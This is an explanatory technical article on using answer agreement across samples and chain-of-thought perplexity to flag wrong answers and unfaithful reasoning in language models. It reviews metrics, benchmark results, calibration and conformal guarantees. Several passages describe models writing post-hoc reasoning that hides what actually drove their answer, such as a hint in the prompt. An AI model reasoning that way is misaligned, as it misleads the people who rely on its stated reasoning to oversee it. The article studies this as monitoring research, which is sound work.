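# Self-consistency variance and chain-of-thought perplexity as indicators of unreliable reasoning

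## What the two indicators measure and why they are used

Self-consistency variance and chain-of-thought perplexity are numbers computed from a large language model's output to flag reasoning that may be unreliable. Self-consistency variance measures how much the model's answers differ when it is asked the same question several times. Chain-of-thought perplexity measures how improbable the wording of the model's reasoning is, according to that model or another one. Both take little computation, and neither requires knowing the right answer. Whether a high value indicates bad reasoning is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether "bad" means that the model's answer is wrong or that its stated reasoning has little to do with how it reached that answer.

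### Tokens, sampling and written reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The draw has an adjustable setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and repeated runs give the same or nearly the same output. Any measure of how much answers vary therefore depends on the temperature, and two studies that sample at T = 0.4 and T = 0.7 measure slightly different quantities.

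A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical example. The model is told that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and is asked what share of the population has at least four. It writes that it needs 24% of 30%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and answers 7.2%. A sample is one complete run, with one reasoning text and one answer.

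### Right answers and faithful reasoning

Correctness is a property of the answer, and 7.2% is correct. Faithfulness is a property of the reasoning text. Lanham and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work on interpretability, call the text faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Variations on the television question show that a correct answer can come with unfaithful reasoning, and a wrong answer with faithful reasoning.

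If the model answers 7.2% because of the multiplication, its answer is right and its reasoning is faithful. If the prompt also says that a professor favours 7.2%, the model might give that answer because of the remark but still write out the multiplication. The answer is then right, but the reasoning is unfaithful. If the model misreads 24% as 20% and so calculates 6%, its answer is wrong but its reasoning is faithful, and a reader can find the mistake. If the prompt instead says that the professor favours 24%, the model might answer 24% because of the remark and write a paragraph on why the owners' figure applies to the whole population. In that case, the answer is wrong and the reasoning is unfaithful.

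"Reliable" is a looser term than "correct" or "faithful" because its meaning depends on what the reader needs. A reader who only wants the percentage can rely on the model if the answer is right, but one who reads the reasoning to learn what influenced the model needs that reasoning to be faithful, which a correct answer doesn't guarantee.

None of the four combinations of faithfulness and correctness is rare. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two expert annotators label reasoning texts from four models on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. Of the texts with correct answers, 605 were faithful and 185 unfaithful. Of those with wrong answers, 189 were faithful and 204 unfaithful. Unfaithful reasoning was more than twice as common with wrong answers (52%) as with correct ones (23%), so the two failures are somewhat correlated, but nearly half of all the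 unfaithful texts ended in a correct answer. The annotators could not look inside the models, so their labels are considered judgements from visible signs, such as skipped steps or one-sided argument, more than measurements of faithfulness.

Post-hoc reasoning is a kind of unfaithfulness in which a model writes text to justify an answer already settled on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues tested for it by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Although their model dates from 2023, the results show how much a single model's dependence on its stated reasoning can differ between tasks.

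### Measuring how much the answers vary

Sampling many answers to the same question and comparing them goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which used the method to improve accuracy. The researchers sampled 40 chains of thought per question, discarded the reasoning and took a majority vote over the answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single chain of thought written by choosing the most probable token at each step. They reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved in several ways that reach the same correct answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to produce different answers.

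The vote also produces a useful by-product, the share of samples that gave the winning answer. This share correlated strongly with accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggested reading low consistency as a sign that the model has low confidence. Later authors have adopted this suggestion in several forms.

"Variance" is a loose name for it. Answers are mostly categories, or numbers whose distance apart means nothing, so the statistician's variance does not apply. What people compute instead starts from the answer shares. Draw K samples, count how many give each distinct answer a, and divide by K to get the share p<sub>a</sub>. Three summaries are common:

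$$\text{agreement} = \max_a p_a \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a \qquad \text{spread} = 1-\sum_a p_a^2$$

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Entropy is zero when all samples agree and ln K when all K samples differ. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The spread is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the samples, with replacement, will differ.

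Suppose ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three answers. Agreement is 0.70. Entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which leaves a spread of 0.46. This slightly underestimates the model's spread because it includes pairs in which a sample is matched with itself. Multiplying by K/(K−1), here 10/9, corrects the error and gives 0.51. Counting the pairs directly gives the same result, since 23 of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

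These are all estimates from a few samples. If ten samples give an agreement of 0.70, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, or about 0.14, so a second batch of ten could easily give 0.6 or 0.8. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The formula fails when all the samples agree, because it then gives an error of zero. Ten matching answers out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that would answer differently in about a quarter of its runs.

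The choice of summary matters more than it may seem. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, point out that agreement ignores everything below the top answer, and they compare it with two alternatives. One is entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers and then subtracted from 1, so that high values mean consistency. The other is the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up. Two splits with the same agreement show how the summaries can part ways:

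| Split of ten samples | Agreement | Entropy (nats) | Spread | Entropy, normalised and reversed | Lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

By plain entropy the 6–4 split is the more consistent of the two lower rows. By the normalised version it is much the less consistent, because two answers have come close to an even share. Somebody who reads "entropy" in a paper has to check which one the authors mean. (The normalised formula also divides by zero when all samples agree, and a user has to set that case to 1 by hand.)

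Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 on nine reasoning datasets and found that no measure was best overall. Agreement did best for most of the open models and for Codex, an older OpenAI model. For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the lead over the runner-up and the normalised entropy did about equally well, and slightly better than agreement. They recommend the lead as a default because it was rarely far from the best.

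The word "self-consistency" has also acquired broader meanings. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, uses it for the match between a model's descriptions of itself and its behaviour, including correct forecasts of its own success rate. Answer agreement is much narrower because it concerns only repeated answers to one question and involves no self-description.

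### Measuring how expected the text is

Perplexity needs the probability that a model assigned to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a reasoning text of N tokens with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>,

$$\text{CoT perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, their negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.693 and 0.051. The mean is 0.268, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 1.31. Perplexity would be 1 if every token were certain, and 2 if the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss. The reciprocal of perplexity, here 0.76, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Some papers instead report this reciprocal as a confidence score, which rises as perplexity falls.

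Perplexity divides by N because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every token, so without the division a long chain of thought would look suspicious merely for being long. But the division also means that one improbable token barely changes the perplexity of a long text. For example, 400 tokens that each have probability 0.95 give a perplexity of 1.053. If one of them, such as a number the whole solution depends on, is replaced with a token of probability 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.065. Lowering the probability of every token from 0.95 to 0.94 would have almost the same effect. The average therefore can't distinguish a single surprising step, which is likely to matter for the answer, from slightly looser wording throughout, which probably isn't.

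The division also does not remove the effect of length entirely. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that output length tends to correlate with correctness, so any score that also correlates with length can look predictive for that reason alone. They add that token probabilities apply to a particular wording, not to its meaning. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, but a model may split its probability between them, which makes each look less certain than the answer is.

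Second-model perplexity applies the same formula to the token probabilities assigned by a model other than the one that wrote the text. It reflects how far the text departs from what that second model would have written, so a difference in style can raise it as much as a difference in logic, whereas a model's perplexity on its own sample reflects how widely its probability was spread across possible next tokens as it wrote.

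Wang and colleagues found some discouraging evidence about perplexity in 2022. They tested a variant of their method that weighted each vote by the length-normalised probability of its text, which is the reciprocal of perplexity. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. They found that the normalised probabilities of the different samples were so close that weighting by them changed almost nothing.

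### Judging an indicator

Researchers test indicators like these on cases they know to be good or bad, and they often use one of three scoring methods.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the indicator ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three wrong answers have spreads of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and two right answers have spreads of 0.3 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher spread in four of the six possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. It is below 1 only because of the wrong answer with a spread of 0, a consistent error that the model gave every time.

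F1 applies once a threshold is fixed and the indicator gives a yes or no for each case. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are bad) and recall (the share of bad cases that are flagged). In the counts from Shen and colleagues, a perfect detector of wrong answers would flag 393 texts, of which 204 contain unfaithful reasoning, and would miss another 185 unfaithful texts. As a detector of unfaithful reasoning, it would therefore have an F1 of 0.52. Flagging every text would score 0.49, so by this measure, knowing exactly which answers are wrong barely helps to detect unfaithfulness. An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

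Calibration concerns the numerical value of a confidence score, not how it ranks answers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the standard example that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. However, Lin and colleagues note that a model with 70% accuracy that reported 0.7 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement, unlike perplexity, lends itself to calibration because it is already a proportion between 0 and 1. The reciprocal of perplexity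 also stays in that range, but a typical token probability of 0.76 does not mean that the answer has a 76% chance of being right.

### Why people use them, and at what price

Answer agreement and perplexity are attractive because they require no labels, training or access to a model's internal activations. A trained error detector needs thousands of labeled answers, and a method that reads activations needs the model's weights.

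Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, argue for the simplest version. They draw five samples at temperature 0.7, extract the final answers, treat 26 and 26.00 as the same, and compute the entropy of the answers' shares. Five samples can split in only seven ways, and they concede that the signal depends mostly on whether all five agree. Over 130 prompts and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, this entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on the model. It did best, at 0.96, on prompts that impose a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the "answer" for those prompts is a program's verdict on whether the output satisfied the constraint, so the entropy already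 includes the result of the marking. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the entropy is computed without that result, the values were 0.68 and 0.66.

Agreement takes much more compute than perplexity because it needs K complete runs. If a chain of thought is 2,000 tokens long, ten samples require 20,000 generated tokens, while perplexity needs only a single run of 2,000, as long as the probabilities are available. Using a second model to compute perplexity adds one pass over the finished text, which is much quicker than generating it. Lyu and colleagues found that calibration improved steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after 15 to 20, and they consider three to five a good choice when compute is limited. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off on newer models. In one test, the Brier score of agreement for Qwen3-8B fell from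 0.143 with five samples to 0.124 with twenty, which took four times the compute. More samples usually helped, but in at least one test of another model they made the score slightly worse.

The two indicators also differ in the access they require. Wang and Zhang call a method black-box if it uses only what a model outputs, and they class token probabilities as internal, white-box information. Answer agreement is black-box by this definition. It uses only the final answers, so it works even when a service hides the reasoning. A program must be able to compare those answers, which is easy for numbers and option letters and hard for essays. CoT perplexity requires either log-probabilities, which some commercial services provide and others withhold, or the full reasoning text and a second model whose probabilities the user can read. Perplexity is therefore black-box only in the second-model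 version, although people often call both indicators black-box.

### The assumed link to faithfulness

Using the two indicators as signs of unfaithful reasoning, and not only of wrong answers, rests on a further assumption. If the stated reasoning determines the answer, sampling again should give the same answer, as repeating a valid derivation does. Reasoning in which each step follows from the last should also consist of tokens to which a model assigns high probability. Varying answers or high perplexity would then suggest that something other than the stated reasoning influences the answer.

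It is plausible that disagreement between samples exposes unfaithful reasoning, but this is a hypothesis, and the opposite is plausible too. Mehta (2026) describes both possibilities in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* If unfaithful samples come from hunches that vary from run to run, disagreement would expose them. If they come from strong prior beliefs, the model will give the same answer every time, with a different justification in each sample. The early results of Lanham and colleagues fit the second explanation well. On their easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a chain of thought, so its answers must have been highly consistent even though the reasoning had almost no influence on them.

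Faithful reasoning can vary as well. On a hard problem, a model may make different mistakes in different runs, with every mistake visible in its written reasoning. Agreement is also measured per question, with ten samples yielding one value, while faithfulness is a property of each sample's text. Even when all ten samples end in the same answer, some may be faithful and others not, and no threshold on agreement could distinguish them.

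Perplexity can be computed for a single text, but it measures something close to fluency. Shen and colleagues include it as a baseline on that basis, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) likewise describes the method as treating fluency as an indicator of faithfulness. There is no obvious reason why a rationalisation should be less fluent than a derivation. Reasoning that leads to an answer the model has already reached may even be easier for it to generate.

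The hypothesis is hard to test because many tests of faithfulness are also tests of consistency. They alter the reasoning or the prompt and check whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that such tests measure the consistency of outputs rather than the model's internal workings. If the label and the indicator both depend on whether answers change, they will be correlated to some extent by construction.

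Mehta counted a sample as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told to answer immediately without reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, the faithful share rose from 0.27 with one sample per question to 0.89 with five. Both conditions used the same model at the same temperature, so drawing more samples should not change the faithful share on average. A jump of that size suggests a fault in the measurement, and the experiment cannot be used to decide between his hypotheses.

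The most recent evidence is more careful, and its results are mixed. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much the answer and each reasoning step depend on the earlier steps that should support them, and how much they depend on other steps. The answer's unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer in every dataset and model, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The correlation between a step's unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty about that step weakened further back in the chain and was sometimes negative. The unfaithfulness of the reasoning text as a whole had no clear association with uncertainty about the answer.

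## How well answer agreement predicts errors in reasoning models

Much of the evidence that low agreement indicates a wrong answer comes from older models, which wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering. Developers now train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write chains of thought that can run to thousands of tokens. Within one sample, such a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Comparing several samples may therefore add less, and each extra sample takes more compute. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how well agreement separates right from wrong answers in these models. They did not examine whether the reasoning was faithful.

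### Agreement with two, five and eight samples

The researchers used three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning effort, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning texts from DeepSeek's much larger R1. Their 17 tasks fall into three groups. The mathematics group contains GSM8K, the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of academic subjects), and 60 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students. The STEM group contains seven other MMLU-Pro subjects and GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions. The third group, loosely labelled "humanities", contains the remaining MMLU-Pro subjects, including law, business and psychology.

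They generated ten samples per question, each up to 60,000 tokens long. To estimate performance with K samples, they drew K of the ten at random for each question, took the majority answer, measured agreement as that answer's share of the K samples, and calculated the AUROC over all questions in the task. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. The models also stated their confidence from 1 to 100 at the end of each sample. Verbalized confidence for K samples is the mean of these numbers over the samples that gave the majority answer, divided by 100. A third score is the simple average of agreement and verbalized confidence.

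| Score | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
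| Average of the two | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement from two samples is a weak indicator, partly because it can take only two values. Either both samples give the same answer and agreement is 1, or they differ and it is 0.5. Suppose the samples match on a share a of the questions that the model gets right and a share b of those it gets wrong. A right answer then outranks a wrong one only if its samples match and the other's do not, and all pairs with equal agreement count half:

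$$\text{AUROC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

An AUROC of 0.666 means that matching samples were 33 percentage points more common for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 41 points in mathematics and 27 in the humanities. Ties are less common with more samples, because agreement among K samples can take K values, from 1/K to 1.

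Drawing more samples also changes the answers being ranked by agreement. In mathematics, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 89.6% with two samples to 91.9% with eight. The vote mostly corrects errors on which the samples were split, which are the easiest to detect from agreement. The remaining errors were therefore probably harder to detect, but agreement still became a better predictor of errors.

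Agreement appears to predict errors best in mathematics, but this depends on AIME, which counts for a third of the mathematics average despite having only 60 problems. Without AIME, the mathematics values are about 0.65, 0.71 and 0.74, slightly below those for STEM. With eight samples, gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of the AIME problems right, so its AUROC there depends on where a single wrong answer ranks. The published error ranges understate this uncertainty because they come from redrawing samples, not questions. Del and colleagues suggest that uncertainty signals are strongest in mathematics because developers train reasoning models mainly on it. Without AIME, mathematics still leads at eight samples for verbalized confidence and the combined score, but not for agreement alone.

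The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With eight samples, agreement scored 0.835 in engineering but only 0.668 in law, where the models answered about half the questions correctly. The lowest score was 0.597, for Qwen3 on GSM8K. The model solved 96% of the problems and must have repeated many of its few mistakes in nearly every sample.

### Combining agreement with verbalized confidence

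The confidence a model states after one sample (verbalized confidence) predicted errors better than agreement between two samples in all three domains. Agreement needed five samples to overtake this single-sample confidence in mathematics and the humanities, and eight in STEM. When both methods used the same number of samples, verbalized confidence stayed ahead on average, but its lead narrowed between five and eight samples, where agreement gained 0.020 to 0.033 depending on the domain and verbalized confidence gained 0.003 to 0.017. A pool of ten samples is too small to show whether agreement would move ahead on average with twenty or forty. Agreement was already ahead on some tasks, such as law, where it scored 0.668 with eight samples, against 0.594 for verbalized confidence.

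Averaging the two signals worked much better than drawing more samples for either one. With two samples, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in STEM and 0.749 in the humanities, higher than either signal alone reached with eight. Del and colleagues emphasise its lead of 0.129 over verbalized confidence from a single sample in mathematics, but some of that lead comes from the second sample. Compared with verbalized confidence from the same two samples, the lead is 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 in the other two domains.

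Four invented questions show why two imperfect signals can combine so well:

| Question | Majority answer | Agreement | Verbalized confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | wrong | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | right | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| D | right | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Agreement alone scores A the same as C and D, so its AUROC is 0.75. Verbalized confidence ranks B above D and ties it with C, for an AUROC of 0.625. Averaging the two signals ranks both right answers above both wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1. Averaging works here because the two signals fail on different questions.

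The example also shows how verbalized confidence breaks ties. Agreement from two samples contributes either 0.5 or 0.25 to the average, so a question on which the samples differ can score higher than one on which they match only if its verbalized confidence is more than 0.5 higher. That difference is so large that, in practice, agreement sorts the questions into two groups and verbalized confidence orders them within each group. With more samples, agreement is less coarse and leaves fewer ties to break, and the combined score's lead over agreement in STEM shrinks from 0.136 with two samples to 0.065 with eight.

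Del and colleagues found further support for this explanation in the rank correlation between the two signals. The correlation was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, which is also where combining the signals helped most. As the number of samples grew, the signals became more correlated and each added less to the other. Nearly any weighting did about as well as equal weights, and performance fell only when one signal had almost no weight.

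Verbalized confidence depends on how the model is asked for it. The prompt in the main experiments told the model to treat its answer as fixed and to concentrate on its doubts and hesitations. In a separate test of prompts, simply asking for a number did better in mathematics (0.732 versus 0.694) but slightly worse in the humanities. Having the model reread its finished reasoning and rate the hedging in it worked worst. Wang and Zhang describe a more general weakness, that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training more than what the model knows. Answer agreement avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model describes itself.

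### Long reasoning and short reasoning

Del and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same total number of tokens, agreement predicted errors much less well at high effort, while verbalized confidence remained a good predictor.

A long sample may already explore and discard alternatives that would otherwise show up as differences between samples. For example, a short run that starts with the wrong formula may go straight to a wrong answer, and another that starts with the right formula will disagree with it. A long run may try both formulas before settling on one, so two long runs are more likely to reach the same answer, even if the model changes its approach repeatedly in both. The remaining errors would then be those that the model's own checking missed, and they would probably recur from one run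 to the next.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from the effect of sample count. If a long sample uses ten times as many tokens as a short one, two long samples use as many tokens as twenty short ones, and agreement among twenty samples is a much finer measure. That alone could account for part of the gap. The explanation also cannot be complete. If a long sample already contained all the useful variation, agreement between samples would add no information to the confidence the model states at the end of it, but in the main experiments agreement added a good deal.

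### Other signals available from text alone

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's outputs, on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions, which agrees with the results of Del and colleagues. On multiple-choice questions, methods that explicitly used the answer options had an advantage.

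On open-ended questions, measuring agreement requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in the comparison, uses a separate language model to test whether two answers imply each other. It groups those that do, so that different wordings of the same answer count together, and computes entropy from each group's share of the answers. The result can be misleading if the method separates compatible answers because they are worded differently, or groups similar answers that differ in a decisive detail.

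Other methods measure agreement differently. SPUQ rewords the question and varies the temperature, which can expose an answer that is stable for one wording but not for others. COTA compares two chains of thought by the share of steps that have an equivalent step in the other chain. Two samples that reach the same answer through different steps have full answer agreement but a low COTA score.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) also examines the reasoning text, using two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the medical licensing questions in MedQA. In the main version of the test, the model writes four chains of thought without seeing the answer options, and a program cuts them into overlapping windows of 30 words. An embedding model converts each window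 and each option into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The predicted answer is the option closest to the second-to-last window, averaged over the four samples, and the distances to all the options determine the confidence.

The last window was a bad choice on GPQA Diamond, where closeness to an option counted as evidence against it, apparently because the closing words restate whatever the model is about to answer. The second-to-last window did not have this problem on any of the three benchmarks.

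Their figures for plain agreement are useful in themselves because they come from larger models than those Del and colleagues used. With four samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.690 for Gemini and 0.747 for Claude on GPQA Diamond. On 200 MMLU-Pro questions with visible options, the values were 0.648 and 0.590, but these are rough estimates because each model gave only about 20 wrong answers. Greater model capability evidently does not by itself make agreement a stronger signal.

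Boubnovski Martell and colleagues claim that combining three signals from four samples predicts errors better than answer agreement across eight samples. The signals are embedding distances in the reasoning text, verbalized confidence, and a "coverage" score. Their median AUROC was 0.78, against 0.71 for agreement, and they did better in all six combinations of model and benchmark. With a different embedding model, the median gain fell from 0.075 to 0.035, but there was still a gain in all six combinations.

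This comparison favours the new method in two ways. As the researchers describe it, the coverage score requires a judge model to check whether a separately generated list of candidates contains the reference answer, which a user who doesn't know the answer could not do. The method also learns its weights from questions with known answers, while agreement needs none. A better test is their comparison of the distance signal with agreement on the answer that the majority vote had already chosen. The distance signal had a median lead of 0.060 across 18 settings, so the text seems to contain information that counting answers misses. But for Claude on GPQA Diamond, agreement scored 0.747, compared with 0.727 for a score that combined the distances with several measures of consistency.

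Verbalized confidence added information to the other two signals in only 6 of the 18 settings. The gains that Del and colleagues found look larger, but they addressed a different question. If the coverage score already uses the right answer, any other signal has less to add.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also looked separately at questions where none of the samples contained the right answer. The share of votes barely distinguished these from correctly answered questions, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61.

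### From agreement to a guarantee

An AUROC describes how well a score ranks answers, but a user also has to decide when to trust one. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that turns a score into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies it to sampled answers as follows:

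1. Collect n calibration questions whose right answers are known, and draw K samples for each.
2. Rank the distinct answers to each question by how often they occur, and record the rank of the right answer. The rank is 1 if the right answer is the most common and infinite if no sample contains it.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the n ranks from lowest to highest and call the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ the threshold M, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
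4. For a new question, return the M most common answers.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 0.10, so the position is 90. If the right answer ranks first on 85 questions, second on 8, and never appears on 6, the 90th rank is 2, and the procedure returns the two most common answers. If the right answer never appears on 12 questions, the 90th rank is infinite, and no list of sampled answers is long enough.

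The guarantee needs only one assumption about the questions, exchangeability, which means that the new question is like a random draw from the same source as the calibration questions. Its rank is then equally likely to fall in any of the n+1 positions, so the returned set contains the right answer with probability at least 1−α. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model gets a higher threshold.

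Mouzouni also proposes a single "reliability level" for a model on a task, which is the number of calibration questions where the right answer ranks first, divided by n+1. It is 85% in the first example, 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, and 66.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. The reliability level is almost the same as the accuracy of the majority vote. It doesn't measure how strong the majority was, since an answer can rank first with ten samples out of ten or with only four. The procedure always returns one answer when M is 1, so agreement affects the output only when M is at least 2. Unanimous samples then still give one answer, while divided samples give several.

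The guarantee is also an average over questions. A 10% failure rate could mean no failures on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and a user looking at a single answer does not know whether its question was easy or hard.

A set of sampled answers cannot include an answer that the model never gave. The sets for GPT-4.1 were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of questions, but they did so for only 83.8% of MMLU questions, 79.2% of film recommendation questions, and 70.7% of programming tasks. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions that the model cannot solve. For questions where at least one sample was right, the sets contained the right answer at least 96% of the time, but someone using the model on new questions cannot tell which ones these are. The MMLU figure is also uncertain, because a test over 100 random splits of the data gives 97.9% for the same model and target.

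The sets are of little use on two of the five benchmarks. The programming tasks group answers by whether the code passes its tests, and the open-ended factual questions group them by whether a judge model considers them correct. The only possible "answers" in a set are therefore "correct" and "incorrect", and a set with both always includes the true label but doesn't help identify it.

The reliability level can be too high by chance when the calibration batch is small. Mouzouni recommends having a person check 50 to 100 majority answers. If 45 out of 50 are right, the level is 45/51, or 88%. But a model whose majority answers are right only 80% of the time would do at least that well in about one batch in twenty. The formal guarantee applies to a failure rate chosen in advance, not to a level calculated from the batch itself.

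There is a similar gap between theory and practice in a rule for saving samples. Mouzouni stops sampling once the most common answer has a large enough lead over the runner-up, and reports that this halves the average number of samples from 20 to about 10 with almost no change in coverage. The lead has to exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2Ck^2/\delta)}{k}}$$

where k is the number of samples so far, C the number of distinct answers and δ the permitted error rate. With δ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, ten unanimous samples give a threshold of 1.29, but a lead can never be more than 1. The experiments must have used a looser rule than this one, so the proof does not cover the reported saving.

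Exchangeability also fails if the developer updates the model after calibration, if users ask harder questions than those in the calibration batch, or if somebody picks questions to make the model give wrong answers. Recalibrating deals with the first case, and reweighting the calibration questions can help with the second if the user can estimate how they differ from the new ones.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to answers, because the procedure does not check the reasoning. If a model took every right answer from a hint in the prompt and then invented a derivation, it would still receive a high reliability level, provided later prompts contained the same kind of hint.

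## When every sample gives the same wrong answer

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives in nearly every sample. Many of the errors that Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found hard to tell from right answers by counting votes are of this kind. Drawing more samples does not expose them, because sampling only measures how consistently the model gives an answer.

### What more samples can measure

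If a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.97, the chance that eight independent samples all give it is 0.97<sup>8</sup>, or 78%. In another 19% of cases, exactly seven of the eight give it, so a user will almost always see strong agreement on the wrong answer.

With 100 samples, at least one will probably differ, but agreement will be close to 0.97. As the number of samples grows, agreement approaches the probability of the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.97 would produce the same pattern. Extra samples measure the spread of the model's answers more precisely, but they don't show how far the most common answer is from the truth.

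Many things can make a wrong answer stable, including a misconception in the training data, a preference for a certain option letter, or a hint in the prompt. The reasoning can still be faithful, as when a model gets a formula wrong and applies the same wrong formula in every sample.

### Counting consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are. They had Llama-3.1-70B mark each model's temperature-0 answer against a reference answer. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as consistent if all the samples meant the same as the original answer, using semantic entropy's test for equivalent meaning.

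Under this definition, a single differing sample makes an error inconsistent. An answer with probability 0.97 would pass only 63% of the time, so some nearly consistent errors were classed as "inconsistent". The low temperature has the opposite effect because it makes samples more alike.

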